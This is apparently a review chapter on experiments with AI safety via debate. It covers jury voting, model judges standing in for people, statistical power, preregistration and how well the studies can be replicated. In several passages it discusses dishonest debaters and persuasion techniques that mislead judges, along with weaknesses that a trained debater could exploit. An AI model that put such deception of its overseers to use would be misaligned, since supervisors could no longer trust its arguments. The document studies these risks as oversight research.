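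Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk. If a technique fools each judge 30% of the time and the judges err independently, it fools the majority of a three-person jury 21.6% of the time and the majority of a seven-person jury 12.6% of the time. But if it fools them all for the same reasons, adding more judges doesn't help. A debater in training would look for weaknesses that the judges share, so the jury needs judges with different weaknesses.

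The study of technologies includes the first real evidence on juries of people. The researchers sorted 216 individual judgments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant, and 65.3% is the highest accuracy that people reached in the study.

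Most of the gain comes from the debate and not from the voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the judgments, individual judges were right about 58.6% of the time after a debate. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right this often:

3 × 0.586² − 2 × 0.586³ ≈ 63%

The groups achieved almost exactly that. Voting therefore added about 4 points but required three times as many judges. It works much better when the individual judges are already good, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, where combining verdicts raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%. If judges are right less than 50% of the time, the same formula shows that a majority vote is wrong more often than any one of them.

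When most members of a group began with a true general belief, the group was right 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% when most began with a false one. Weighting members' judgments by confidence corrected only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did. It also depends on confident judges being more accurate. That was true in the study of technologies, where the more confident judgments were right about three quarters of the time, but in the Brown University study the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

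Letting judges talk to each other did not make them more accurate. After reading a debate alone, 127 people joined online discussions in groups of two to four, with a researcher as a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each joined a chat with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence also rose. A team that wants to use several judges would do better to collect their votes separately.

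Juries of language models did no better overall. The researchers built panels from copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. When the panel had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted a panel that never agreed as wrong. But the panels also showed strong conformity. Members in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for members of the majority. Going from three copies to seven brought no significant improvement.

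Mixed panels of seven, made up of five models with different personal backgrounds in their instructions, did improve after discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the argument for diversity, but the researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so either could be responsible. They also point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements and had no chance to learn what works on a particular jury. We still don't know whether a diverse jury can resist a debater trained to persuade it.

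### Can language models stand in for human judges?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers may use language models instead, in a pilot study or even in the whole experiment. Whether this makes sense depends on the model's purpose, because a model meant to replace people as supervisors should be as accurate as possible, while one meant to predict what people would do should make the mistakes that people make.

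Rahman and colleagues compared human judges with model judges told to imitate a person with a particular background and beliefs about COVID-19. These imitations were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models with no such instructions. This supports using them as supervisors, though a model may already know many of the answers from its training. Using them to predict how accurately people would judge would give an estimate about 8 points too high.

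In the study of technologies, the differences go beyond average accuracy. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers before and after a debate:

| Judge | Began with the true belief | Began with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

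People who began with a false belief became much more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved but stayed far behind people. The models also stuck much more closely to their starting beliefs than people did. One reason may be that the researchers assigned the models their beliefs, telling each one to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that doesn't change its mind may just be following the first instruction, which a person with a real misconception doesn't have.

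Removing the instructions doesn't solve the problem, because the models then knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The model a team chose for its pilot would therefore determine whether it expected debate to help or harm human judges. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief also did better after consultancy than after debate, whereas people with false beliefs did better after debate.

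The detective stories allow a more direct check. The Brown University team had planned to compare people with models and then dropped the comparison as less central, but it published the models' verdicts. On the four plain debates, the results were:

| | True side spoke first | True side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% of 32 | 32% of 40 |
| Six language models | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The second pair of stories was easier for the models but much harder for people. Four debates are too few to show much about models in general, but a pilot with these six models would have missed the largest effect in the human data. The team also argues that its filter worked, because debates that swayed a model also swayed people in the same direction. That makes models useful for finding promising material, but it doesn't show the size of the effect, because people never saw the debates that the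 models had rejected.

Model judges are still worth using before a human study. They can read hundreds of transcripts overnight and reveal a debater who concedes, a question with an obvious answer, or instructions that confuse everyone. With some models, swapping the order of the speeches is essential because the order can change the verdict. Given the same speeches, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference for either position.

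Before replacing people for more than this, a team would need to have people and models judge the same transcripts and check whether they get the same ones wrong. Similar average accuracy is not enough. The uninstructed models in the COVID-19 study came within a third of a point of human accuracy, but they could have been wrong about entirely different claims.

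## How many judgments does a study need, and how should they be analysed?

Human judgments take a lot of time to collect, so teams often collect too few to measure the differences they are looking for. In the New York study, each human debate needed two debaters who had read a whole story, plus a judge, and the study took nearly a year from first pilots to final results. The team collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (reported *p* = 0.04 for the difference).

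### A power calculation

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant at the 5% level. If the true accuracies in two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

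A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 ensures that 80% of studies will pass that mark. The term in square brackets measures how much right and wrong answers vary by chance. For accuracies of 84% and 74%, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01 ≈ 256

Two groups of that size would take 512 sessions, more than the 413 that the New York team collected in all four of its conditions. Smaller gaps are far more expensive, because the gap is squared:

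| True accuracies | Gap | Judgments needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 84% and 64% | 20 points | 72 |
| 84% and 74% | 10 points | 256 |
| 84% and 79% | 5 points | 942 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 384 |

The last row needs more judgments than the other 10-point gap because answers vary most when judges are right about half the time.

With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the New York study had about 46% power to detect a 10-point gap, which means a study of this size would miss a gap that large slightly more often than not. Its result was significant, but low power also makes significant results less trustworthy, because in a study this small the observed gap has to be about 10 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points, only studies that overestimated it by about a factor of two would reach significance.

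The published figures correspond to 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, *p* would have been 0.06.

### When judgments are not independent

The power calculation assumes that judgments are independent, but a careless judge will tend to be wrong in several sessions, and a confusing story will mislead several judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their main test also assumes independence and that this is not strictly true. They drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions, and the mix of participants differed between conditions.

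Suppose that each judge makes *m* judgments, and that *r* is the correlation between any two judgments by the same judge. If a single judgment has variance *σ*², the average of one judge's *m* judgments has variance:

(*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

It would be *σ*²/*m* if the judgments were independent. The term in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of judgments by it gives the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. The two numbers are equal when *r* is 0, but when *r* is 1, eight judgments by one person carry only as much information as one.

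The 19 New York participants judged about eight human debates each. If *r* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, and the 154 debates provide about as much information as 114 independent ones. The number needed per group rises proportionally, from 256 to about 346.

The value 0.05 is only an illustration, but the New York team's statistical model estimates how much judges differ in each condition. If the 19 participants shared the sessions equally, those estimates convert roughly to these values:

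| Condition | Sessions | Sessions per judge | *r* | Equivalent independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 8 | 0.025 | 130 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 5 | 0.09 | 70 |
| AI debate | 87 | 4.6 | 0.12 | 60 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4 | 0.32 | 40 |

The estimates are rough, especially for the AI conditions, but repeated judging appears to lose little information in human debates and much more in consultancies.

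These losses apply to accuracy in a single condition, or to a comparison in which each condition has its own judges. When the same people judge both conditions, a good judge raises both scores, so general skill largely cancels out of the difference. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much debate's advantage varies between judges. A team can use this by giving every judge the same number of debates and consultancies, in random order.

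### The New York team's checks

An appendix to the New York paper has two checks on the assumption of independence. One is for signs that the story or the question determined the outcome. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would tend to vary less than verdicts in general. The variance within stories was slightly lower than the overall variance in human consultancies (0.19 compared with 0.20) and higher in the other three conditions. This is reassuring, but there were on average fewer than three human debates per story, and fewer than two sessions per story in each of the other conditions, so the check could easily miss a moderate effect.

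The other check is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between conditions while allowing for differences between judges. It predicts the log-odds of a right verdict by adding four terms:

overall level + effect of the condition + judge's general skill + judge's extra skill in that condition

In the model, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in human consultancies as in human debates, a difference that is still statistically significant, but only barely (*p* = 0.0487). The model has no term for the debaters, who also took part in many sessions. One skilled liar who often played the consultant could therefore have lowered the consultancy score, and this would appear in the model as an effect of consultancy itself.

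### Conditions added midway

Collection ran from February to August 2023, but consultancies started only in June and AI debaters in July. The researchers say they were trying to collect as much data as possible with limited engineering time and staff, and had not planned every condition in advance. Participants also came and went between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others.

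Staff changes alone can produce a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of judges is right 90% of the time and another 75%, whichever method they use. If the better group judges two thirds of the debates but only one third of the consultancies, the scores will be:

Debate: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 75% = 85%

Consultancy: 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 75% = 80%

Debate appears to be 5 points better although the method made no difference. The mixed-effects model corrects for this kind of imbalance among judges but not among debaters.

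It also treats each judge's skill as constant over seven months, so it cannot correct for the judges' growing experience, which may have helped them in consultancies. The consultants had practised too, some by defending wrong answers in debates for months before they first had to deceive a judge with no opponent present. Their experience would have widened the gap.

A team that adds a condition midway can make the comparison fairer by continuing to run the old condition alongside it and comparing only sessions from the same period. In New York, this would mean comparing the consultancies only with the human debates held from June onwards. That would leave fewer debates, so the comparison would have even less statistical power.

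### Many judgments per person, or one?

If a study recruits a few judges and uses them repeatedly, the team trains each person only once, the judges become skilled, and researchers can compare each judge's results under different methods. But judges carry over what they learn. Someone who has just seen a debater exposed for misquoting may be more suspicious in the next session, even if it tests a different method.

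*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids this by giving each participant only one debate or consultancy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from a Brown University team, does the same. Such results describe novices, however, and may underestimate what trained supervisors could do. Every judgment also requires a new recruit, who has to read the instructions and may need a practice round.

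Using a small panel saves less than it seems to. Suppose that each method has its own judges, *r* is 0.05, and the study needs the information of 256 independent judgments per method:

| Judges per method | Judgments per judge | Total judgments per method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 40 | 9 | 360 |
| 20 | 34 | 680 |
| 10 | No number is enough | – |

As *m* grows, the information from a panel approaches that of (number of judges)/*r* independent judgments. Ten judges can therefore provide no more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent judgments, however long they work. Further judgments make the estimates for those ten people more precise but add little information about other judges. Having the same judges use both methods reduces this problem when comparing the methods, but a team that wants to know how accurate judges are in general still needs enough judges.

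The same limit applies to stories and transcripts. The Brown University study had 369 judges but only four stories, and among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.13 between judgments of the same story, though four stories are too few to estimate it well. With about 92 judges per story, the design effect is roughly 13, so the 369 judgments provide about as much evidence of accuracy on new stories as 29 independent ones would.

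The study's main comparison is less vulnerable to differences in story difficulty because the researchers manipulated each side's speeches equally often in each story. An easy or hard story therefore affects both halves of the comparison.

### A power analysis for a different question

The researchers who studied little-known technologies used the program G\*Power to calculate their sample size in advance. They had five conditions and two kinds of judge, those who began with a true general belief and those who began with a false one. They planned to test the interaction between these factors, meaning whether the effect of the method depends on the judge's starting belief. To detect a medium-sized effect with 80% power, they needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of the ten groups, and they finished with 507.

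A "medium" effect is large in this setting. The researchers used an effect size of *f* = 0.25, where *f* is the standard deviation of the effects divided by that of individual results. When judges are right about half the time, individual results have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If only two groups of equal size were being compared, *f* = 0.25 would mean a gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

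With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, the study had 80% power to detect a true gap of about 21 points, but only about 25% power to detect a gap of 10 points. Although the study exceeded its planned sample size, it was too small to show whether debate beats consultancy by a realistic margin. A power analysis should be based on the comparison that the conclusion depends on and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

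Comparing each judge's answer before and after the debate requires fewer judges, because each acts as their own control. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only the judges who changed their answer. After the debates, 19 judges moved from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand.

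### Clustered tests

Some participants in the study of technologies discussed a debate in online rooms of two to four people. Members of the same room influence each other, so the researchers treated each room as a unit:

1. For each room, they calculated the net change in the number of right answers.
2. They randomly reversed the sign of each room's change, as if improvement and decline were equally likely, and added up the results.
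3. They repeated this many times to see how often chance alone would produce a total as large as the real one.

When each room has one person, this is equivalent to McNemar's test. When several people share a room, it prevents one persuasive member from counting as several separate pieces of evidence.

In the condition where people read about one subject and answered about another, the researchers also allowed for similarities between judgments on the same general topic, and the 95% interval for accuracy was 49% to 67%. For the main debates, they used a McNemar test that treated all 92 judges as independent, although the judges shared ten general topics. If one topic had unusually persuasive debates, the judgments on it, about nine in all, could have shifted together.

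### Correcting for many comparisons

If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Both October 2026 studies used the Holm correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less than that number, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match.

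The Brown University team applied this to its four persuasion techniques:

| Technique | Original *p* | Multiplied by | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.052 | 4 | 0.209 |
| Anchoring | 0.105 | 3 | 0.315 |
| Fallacies | 0.201 | 2 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | 0.201 | 1 | 0.401 |

The *p*-values in the table are rounded, so the products can differ slightly in the last digit. With about 75 people per technique, the study had 80% power only for shifts of at least 15 or 16 points, roughly twice the average shift it found. It would have needed about 250 people per technique to detect a shift of 8.6 points reliably.

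In the study of technologies, the improvement after debate was still significant when corrected for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). The correction depends on which tests the researchers group together, so they should choose the grouping before they see the results.

### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. This makes it harder for them to try several analyses and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. The Brown University team preregistered its study on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. It planned for 400 participants, with 5 for each of the 64 manipulated debates and 20 for each of the 4 plain ones.

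An appendix to the Brown University study lists the departures from that plan:

| Preregistered plan | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Exclude people who fail a comprehension or attention check, with neither check specified | Used the comprehension check to screen people before they started, and later excluded those who failed a story question or read faster than 400 words a minute |
| Pay a $1 bonus for a right verdict | Paid $0.50 to save money |
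| Release the study to 20 people, then to the other 380 | Paused to check data quality after 20, 80 and 160 people |
| Test whether people and language models judge differently | Dropped this test as less central |
| Report odds ratios | Reported shifts in percentage points, which are easier to interpret |

The change to the exclusions deserves the most attention because 29 of the 31 people excluded were removed for reading too fast, under a rule that was not in the original plan. The other 2 had failed the story question.

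Extra pauses can also lead to false positives if researchers check the results at each pause and stop as soon as they are significant, because every check is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. The team still collected all 400 submissions, so the pauses did not lead it to stop early. Its main hypothesis, that the techniques would shift votes towards the side using them, was also in the original plan. The association between physical evidence and accuracy emerged only after two researchers had read the judges' explanations and sorted them into categories, so it needs to be confirmed in a new study.

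## How much of the know-how is written down, and could a new team work from it?

A new team could rebuild most of the rules of these experiments from public material, and for two of the studies it could also reuse the website where judges read the debates. It would find much less help with training people to judge well or to defend a wrong answer convincingly. The New York group learned this through months of practice and regular meetings.

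How much is missing depends on what the team wants to do. It needs only the recorded judgments to recalculate a result, and the transcripts to try new judges on old debates. If it wants to hold new debates between people, it also needs debaters who know how to debate in this format, and rules for situations the original designers didn't foresee.

### What each team published

| Study | Instructions and training | Pilots, changes and exclusions | Question selection | Code, transcripts and data |
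|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Full debate rules, and what judges should assume | Abandoned formats, with reasons | Six criteria | Excerpts and worked examples, but no success rates |
| Michael and colleagues | Rules, scoring, feedback form, and tips for consultancies and AI debates | An appendix on the pilots | Filters, and the share of questions from each part of QuALITY | Platform code, a dataset, 20 randomly chosen transcripts and others with comments |
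| Khan and colleagues | Training and selection of judges, partly in an appendix | Number of judges dropped, and an appendix on how the prompts changed | Filters, also available as code | Website code, debates and 6,476 judgments |
| Recchia and colleagues | What participants heard about the AI's accuracy, and suggested ways to question it | Changes to pay and instructions between batches | Four subjects, with the model right on three questions in four | New analysis of Bowman and colleagues' transcripts |
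| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Prompts for debaters and consultants, in an appendix | Reasons for excluding people | An appendix on how the researchers built the 100 items | A public repository for code and data |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Order of tasks, and the questionnaire | Preregistered plan, departures from it, and 31 exclusions | How the researchers chose the stories and the rival suspects | The 68 debates |

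Published code can help readers find errors in a paper. Khan and colleagues' methods section gives the test set for human judges as 153 questions and the development set as 47, but the instructions for their code, ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, give the test set as 47. The main human results rest on 47 questions, so the paper probably has the two numbers the wrong way round. The code is also unclear in places. To load those 47 questions, a user has to set an option called "human_experiments" to 8, and the instructions don't explain what the 8 means.

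The repository also holds the website, an example script for a human trial, and the debates that people judged. Another script runs every protocol on ten questions with a language model in each role. One outsider used the code to run the protocols on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, which took about four hours and cost around $60. Repeating the human trials would be much more work, since the original judging took more than a thousand hours. The instructions explain how to start the website, but not how to find or train the people who will use it.

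The code also goes out of date. The examples in the repository use Claude 2.1 and a November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Once their developers withdraw these models, nobody can generate the same debates again, although new judges can still read the stored ones.

That makes transcripts the most useful thing to release, because other people can use them to answer questions the original team did not ask. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the conversations from Bowman's sandwiching study and found a simpler explanation for part of its success. Another team could similarly use the Brown University debates to test whether trained judges resist the rhetoric better than people recruited through Prolific, without writing any new debates.

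### Rerunning the New York study

The New York study has one of the fullest records, so it is a good test of what a new team would still have to work out. The paper gives the rules, the length limits and the scoring formula, with a proof that the formula rewards honesty. Its appendices contain the prompts for GPT-4, a 19-item feedback form and lessons from the group's meetings. The platform code is in a branch of a public repository named after the experiments.

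The appendix on pilots is short but unusually practical. The six researchers who took part first tried the game on themselves, and the appendix explains why they settled on simultaneous openings, alternating replies, comments from the judge, the character limits and the penalty for extra rounds. These explanations let a team using other questions tell which choices to reconsider. For example, Michael and colleagues expect that other kinds of question may need different length limits. They also describe the failed pilot format, in which judges made no comments. But the appendix doesn't give the number of pilot sessions or include their transcripts, so a reader can't tell how many debates each rule is based on.

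A bigger gap is that the paper has the least advice about human debate, the study's main condition and the one with the best results. The feedback meetings concentrated on the newer conditions, consultancies and AI debaters, so nearly all the resulting tips for judges and players are about those. Examples of the tips are that judges should ask for quotes from both ends of the story and shouldn't trust a consultant merely for being responsive, and that everyone should hide their frustration. A new team could recruit student debaters and give them the rules, but it would have to discover for itself what the New York participants had learned in their first months.

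#### May the honest debater lie?

One of the annotated transcripts is about a story called "Stalemate in Space". The judge had to decide whether a man named Perat trusted a woman named Evelyn or had read her mind and manipulated her. The correct answer was that he trusted her because she had fooled him. The debate turned into an argument about who had shot another character. The honest debater lied about the story, thinking it would help, and the opponent pointed this out. The judge finished 99% sure of the wrong answer.

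The researchers write that they "never specified what strategies debaters could use". In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a judge would automatically vote against a debater caught lying. The New York team relaxed this rule because human debaters misread stories and a judge can't always tell a lie from a mistake. Judges usually turned against an obvious liar anyway, and this became an unwritten norm in the group.

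A new team has to decide whether to tell the honest debater not to lie. Forbidding lies would come closer to the game OpenAI's researchers had in mind, where one side is always honest, while allowing them shows what people do when they only want to win. The choice could affect the results, since the New York researchers found a lie by the honest debater in 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

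#### Quotes outside the highlighting

The rules limit how much of the story a debater can quote with highlighting, but no rule covers typing out passages as ordinary text. In the consultancy about "The Cool War", the consultant copied long stretches of dialogue this way. The judge tolerated this for several rounds, then asked for highlighted quotes only.

A judge who accepts unhighlighted quotes sees more of the story than the official figures show, and has no guarantee that the quotes are real. A team could ban such quotes, count them towards the limit or let each judge decide. If the judges decide, experienced ones will probably insist on highlighting sooner than beginners.

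#### How long did a debate take?

Participants could log in whenever they liked, but the researchers also set aside hours each week when they asked people to take their turns, so that debates would move at nearly the pace of a live conversation. This didn't always work. In the transcript of the debate about "The Cool War", the judge apologises for overlooking some evidence and writes, "not sure where I was mentally last week". A week's gap gives a dishonest debater time to think of a more convincing lie, and the judge may forget parts of the debate.

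Another transcript, from the random sample, concerns a people called the Uxen. One debater says partway through that they took over from someone else. The second debater spends a turn asking the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. The judge ends the debate, complaining that it has taken too long and that the second debater's emojis are annoying, and gives the other side 99%. The verdict was right, so it counts as a success for debate. Irritation seems to have influenced it, but so did the evidence, since the judge was already at 75% for that answer. Only the original interface displayed the emojis, so readers of the printed transcript can't see them.

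The random sample has only five transcripts per condition, so readers can't tell how often such things happened. With the time of every turn and a note of each change of player, they could check whether slow debates produced more mistakes.

#### Small inconsistencies

The published prompt for GPT-4 contains two different length limits. Near the start, it gives a maximum number of quoted words, which the program calculates by dividing the character limit by five. In a debate, that gives 50 words. The end of the prompt allows up to 250 words of quotes and 750 words in total, which are the human debaters' limits with "characters" changed to "words". GPT-4's speeches averaged about 600 characters, so it seems to have roughly kept to the tighter limit. But it quoted much less than people did, and a new team can't tell whether a clearer instruction would have changed that.

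The feedback form also has an error. Its item about the protocol repeats the question about the interface, so anyone reusing the form would have to write the missing question. The main results cover 154 human debates, but a table in the appendix lists 155. One debate would hardly change the accuracy, but its verdict could determine whether the study's main result is significant.

The released dataset may explain the extra debate, and the platform code may contain the prompt as GPT-4 received it. Neither is likely to help with the labels for judges' errors, which depend on someone's reading of the transcripts. One reader may blame an error on an inattentive judge when another would blame a confusing debate. Four of the authors did this analysis, but the paper gives no measure of how well they agreed. A new team could label the same transcripts independently and compare the results.

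### Where the failures are recorded

The debate rules that OpenAI abandoned are recorded in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. In it, Barnes and colleagues describe the team's work from the second half of 2019. They explain why free text, Mechanical Turk and questions about slinkies didn't work, and they propose a game for teams of two that nobody had tested. A researcher who looked only in journals and conference proceedings could easily miss the post and try the same things again.

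Researchers can publish a failure as a paper when it is a measured null result. Parrish and colleagues reported in the titles of their 2022 studies that short debates did not help. An abandoned rule is harder to publish because a team usually drops it after a few bad sessions, long before it has enough data for a statistical test. A paper about the final protocol also has little room for earlier versions. The forum suited OpenAI's researchers because they could describe problems there without claiming to have measured them.

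Some results are even harder to find. In a forum comment, Dan Valentine, who co-wrote Khan's study, mentions that the team had GPT-4 judge the human debates and consultancies from New York. GPT-4 was more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often. This is valuable evidence about whether a model can replace a human judge, but it "didn't make it into the paper". The comment has no figures, so nobody can combine the result with others.

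A forum post is also easier to lose than a paper. The New York team cites archived copies of OpenAI's posts with the date of access, which is a quick and sensible precaution.

### How the know-how travelled

Several people worked on more than one of these studies:

| Person | Studies |
|---|---|
| Samuel Bowman | The QuALITY dataset, both 2022 debate studies, the 2022 sandwiching study, the New York study and Khan's study |
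| Ethan Perez | The one-turn debate study, the sandwiching study and Khan's study |
| Vishakh Padmakumar | QuALITY, the two-turn debate study and the New York study |
| Julian Michael | The New York study and Rahman's study of views on COVID-19 |

Shared authors may carry tacit knowledge from one study to another, but authors do different jobs. In the New York study, Bowman worked on the direction, design, writing and funding. Michael and Salsabila Mahdi recruited and managed the debaters with help from David Rein, and these three ran the feedback sessions with Jackson Petty. Bowman could therefore bring to Khan's study a good understanding of why the New York team had chosen its design, but it was mostly other people who had coached a panel week after week. Michael, who had helped run the sessions, later took part in Rahman's study.

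The teams also talked to each other. The New York team thanks two groups for comments on a draft: Barnes, Christiano and Irving, who had tried debate at OpenAI, and Khan, Valentine and their co-author John Hughes, who were about to try it with language models. Barnes and colleagues trace the idea of cross-examination to a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss.

Two studies come closest to testing whether a new team can work from the written record. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers little-known technologies, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is the Brown University study of detective stories. Neither Bowman nor Michael co-wrote either paper, so both teams probably worked mainly from what others had published, though they may also have had private advice.

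### What later teams kept and dropped

| Feature in New York | Khan and colleagues | Study of technologies | Brown University study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy as a comparison | Kept | Kept | Plain debates instead |
| Simultaneous openings | Extended to every round | Extended to every round, with each debate shown in both orders | Fixed speaking order within each story |
| Judge questions the debaters | In one of two debate conditions | In consultancies only | No |
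| Judge decides when to stop | No, three rounds | No, three rounds | No, six speeches |
| Same judges in many sessions | Kept | One session each | One debate each |
| Score based on the judge's credence | Confidence ratings | Confidence ratings | Confidence ratings, and a fixed bonus for the right verdict |

Consultancy was easy to pass on in writing because it takes only a few sentences to explain. The researchers who studied technologies could adopt it by following the New York paper and its successors. They learned to control the speaking order partly from written work and partly from their own experiments. They had earlier evidence that a judge may favour the second speaker when debaters take turns, which *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports for language models. They therefore had both sides write at the same time and made two versions of each of their 100 debates.

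The Brown University researchers knew that speaking order can influence people, but they kept it fixed within each story, so they could not separate its effect from the story's difficulty. The New York appendix had warned that an opening speech can frame the whole debate. A written warning helps only if a team sees how it applies to its own design, and a colleague who had run such debates might have raised the problem earlier. However, the format made the problem harder to fix because later speeches answered earlier ones.

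Live questioning is the clearest example of a feature that outside teams dropped. Michael and colleagues advise future experimenters to let judges question debaters and to leave the number of rounds open. The two 2026 teams did neither in their debates. The reason may well be cost, because hundreds of people can read the same finished debate, while a judge who asks questions needs debaters to answer them. With human debaters, that would mean paying two more people for every session. With models, the debates would at least have to run live, and no two judges would read the same text, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of one rhetorical technique.

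Rahman's study, which Michael co-wrote, kept consultancy, questions from the judge and repeated judging, with about 13 sessions per person. Khan's study, which Bowman co-wrote, also kept all three in some form. The two teams without these links kept fewer features. We would expect this if know-how passed through people, but a handful of studies can't establish that it did. The linked teams also used small panels of judges, which make live questions practical, whereas the others recruited hundreds of strangers.

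A team may even leave out a feature because it learned from earlier work. Khan and colleagues didn't let judges end the debate, partly because they knew that judges in the New York experiment often stopped too early. The New York team discussed OpenAI's recursive rules in its paper but chose free text because it wanted to test whether debate could help with supervision, rather than find the limits of perfect play. To show that know-how had been lost, we would need to find a team that wanted a feature but couldn't make it work, or that repeated a mistake without knowing that others had made it.

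### Can people repeat a human evaluation from a paper?

Human evaluations in language technology research, in which people typically rate or compare texts written by computers, offer a less encouraging comparison. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes a search by Belz and colleagues for published evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers had both low enough barriers to a repeat and enough obtainable information, even though the team could write to the authors. The team also found that all but one of the experiments it had selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether a repeat would be meaningful. It had to change its plan from repeating the original experiments to standardising each one and then having it carried out twice.

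The 13% doesn't carry over directly to debate studies. Several of these have long appendices and public code, so they are probably better documented than a typical rating study. But a rating study usually needs a set of texts, a scale and some raters, while a debate study also needs people or models who argue well, and their skill affects the result. A new team could follow every instruction from New York and still get lower accuracy because its honest debaters were weaker, or higher accuracy because its dishonest debaters were weaker. To tell a failed replication from a difference in the debaters' skill, the team would need a common set of transcripts for judges or some measure of that skill.

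Standardising first would suit debate studies. Two teams could agree on the instructions, training and questions, then each recruit its own judges and show them the same finished transcripts. Any difference in results would then come from the judges or from how the teams handled them. The teams could add live debates once they understood those effects.

Reporting checklists address the problem earlier, while researchers still remember what they did. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) provides one for human baselines, which are people's scores on a test, reported for comparison with a model's. The checklist covers designing the test, recruiting participants, running the test, analysing the results and documenting the work. Wei and colleagues used it to review 115 human baselines and found shortcomings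 in existing practice.

Much of this applies to human judges, including how researchers recruited them, what they paid them and whom they excluded. But in a human baseline, people usually answer the questions themselves, so a debate team has to add items on the instructions to the debaters, what each side could see and whether anyone changed the rules during the study. A checklist also has limits, because a team can tick "training described" after writing one sentence that leaves out what a newcomer needs.

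### The turn to model judges

Since 2024, language models have done a growing share of the judging. Kenton and colleagues used only model judges. So did the 2024 self-play experiments and the 2026 research on debate training, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Even the study of technologies, which has an unusually large human part, analysed only 507 human decisions, compared with more than 75,000 from models.

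The COVID-19 experiments came out in 2025, and three more studies with human participants followed in 2026. But a researcher can now work on debate for years without recruiting a human judge. Running these studies takes ordinary skills that fade without use, such as noticing when a judge has stopped trying, explaining a scoring rule to a newcomer, or keeping a dishonest debater motivated after several losses. Most of the New York judges were undergraduates in 2023 and have probably graduated by now. New students could learn the same skills if someone taught them.

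The opposite view is that models make human studies easier. Khan and colleagues adjusted their debaters' prompts by measuring how often model judges believed the debaters, so people did not have to read all the early versions. The Brown University team also screened its debates on models first. A team that can find a broken prompt overnight can save its human judges for questions only they can answer. Models have also replaced the debaters, who were the most expensive people in the experiment.

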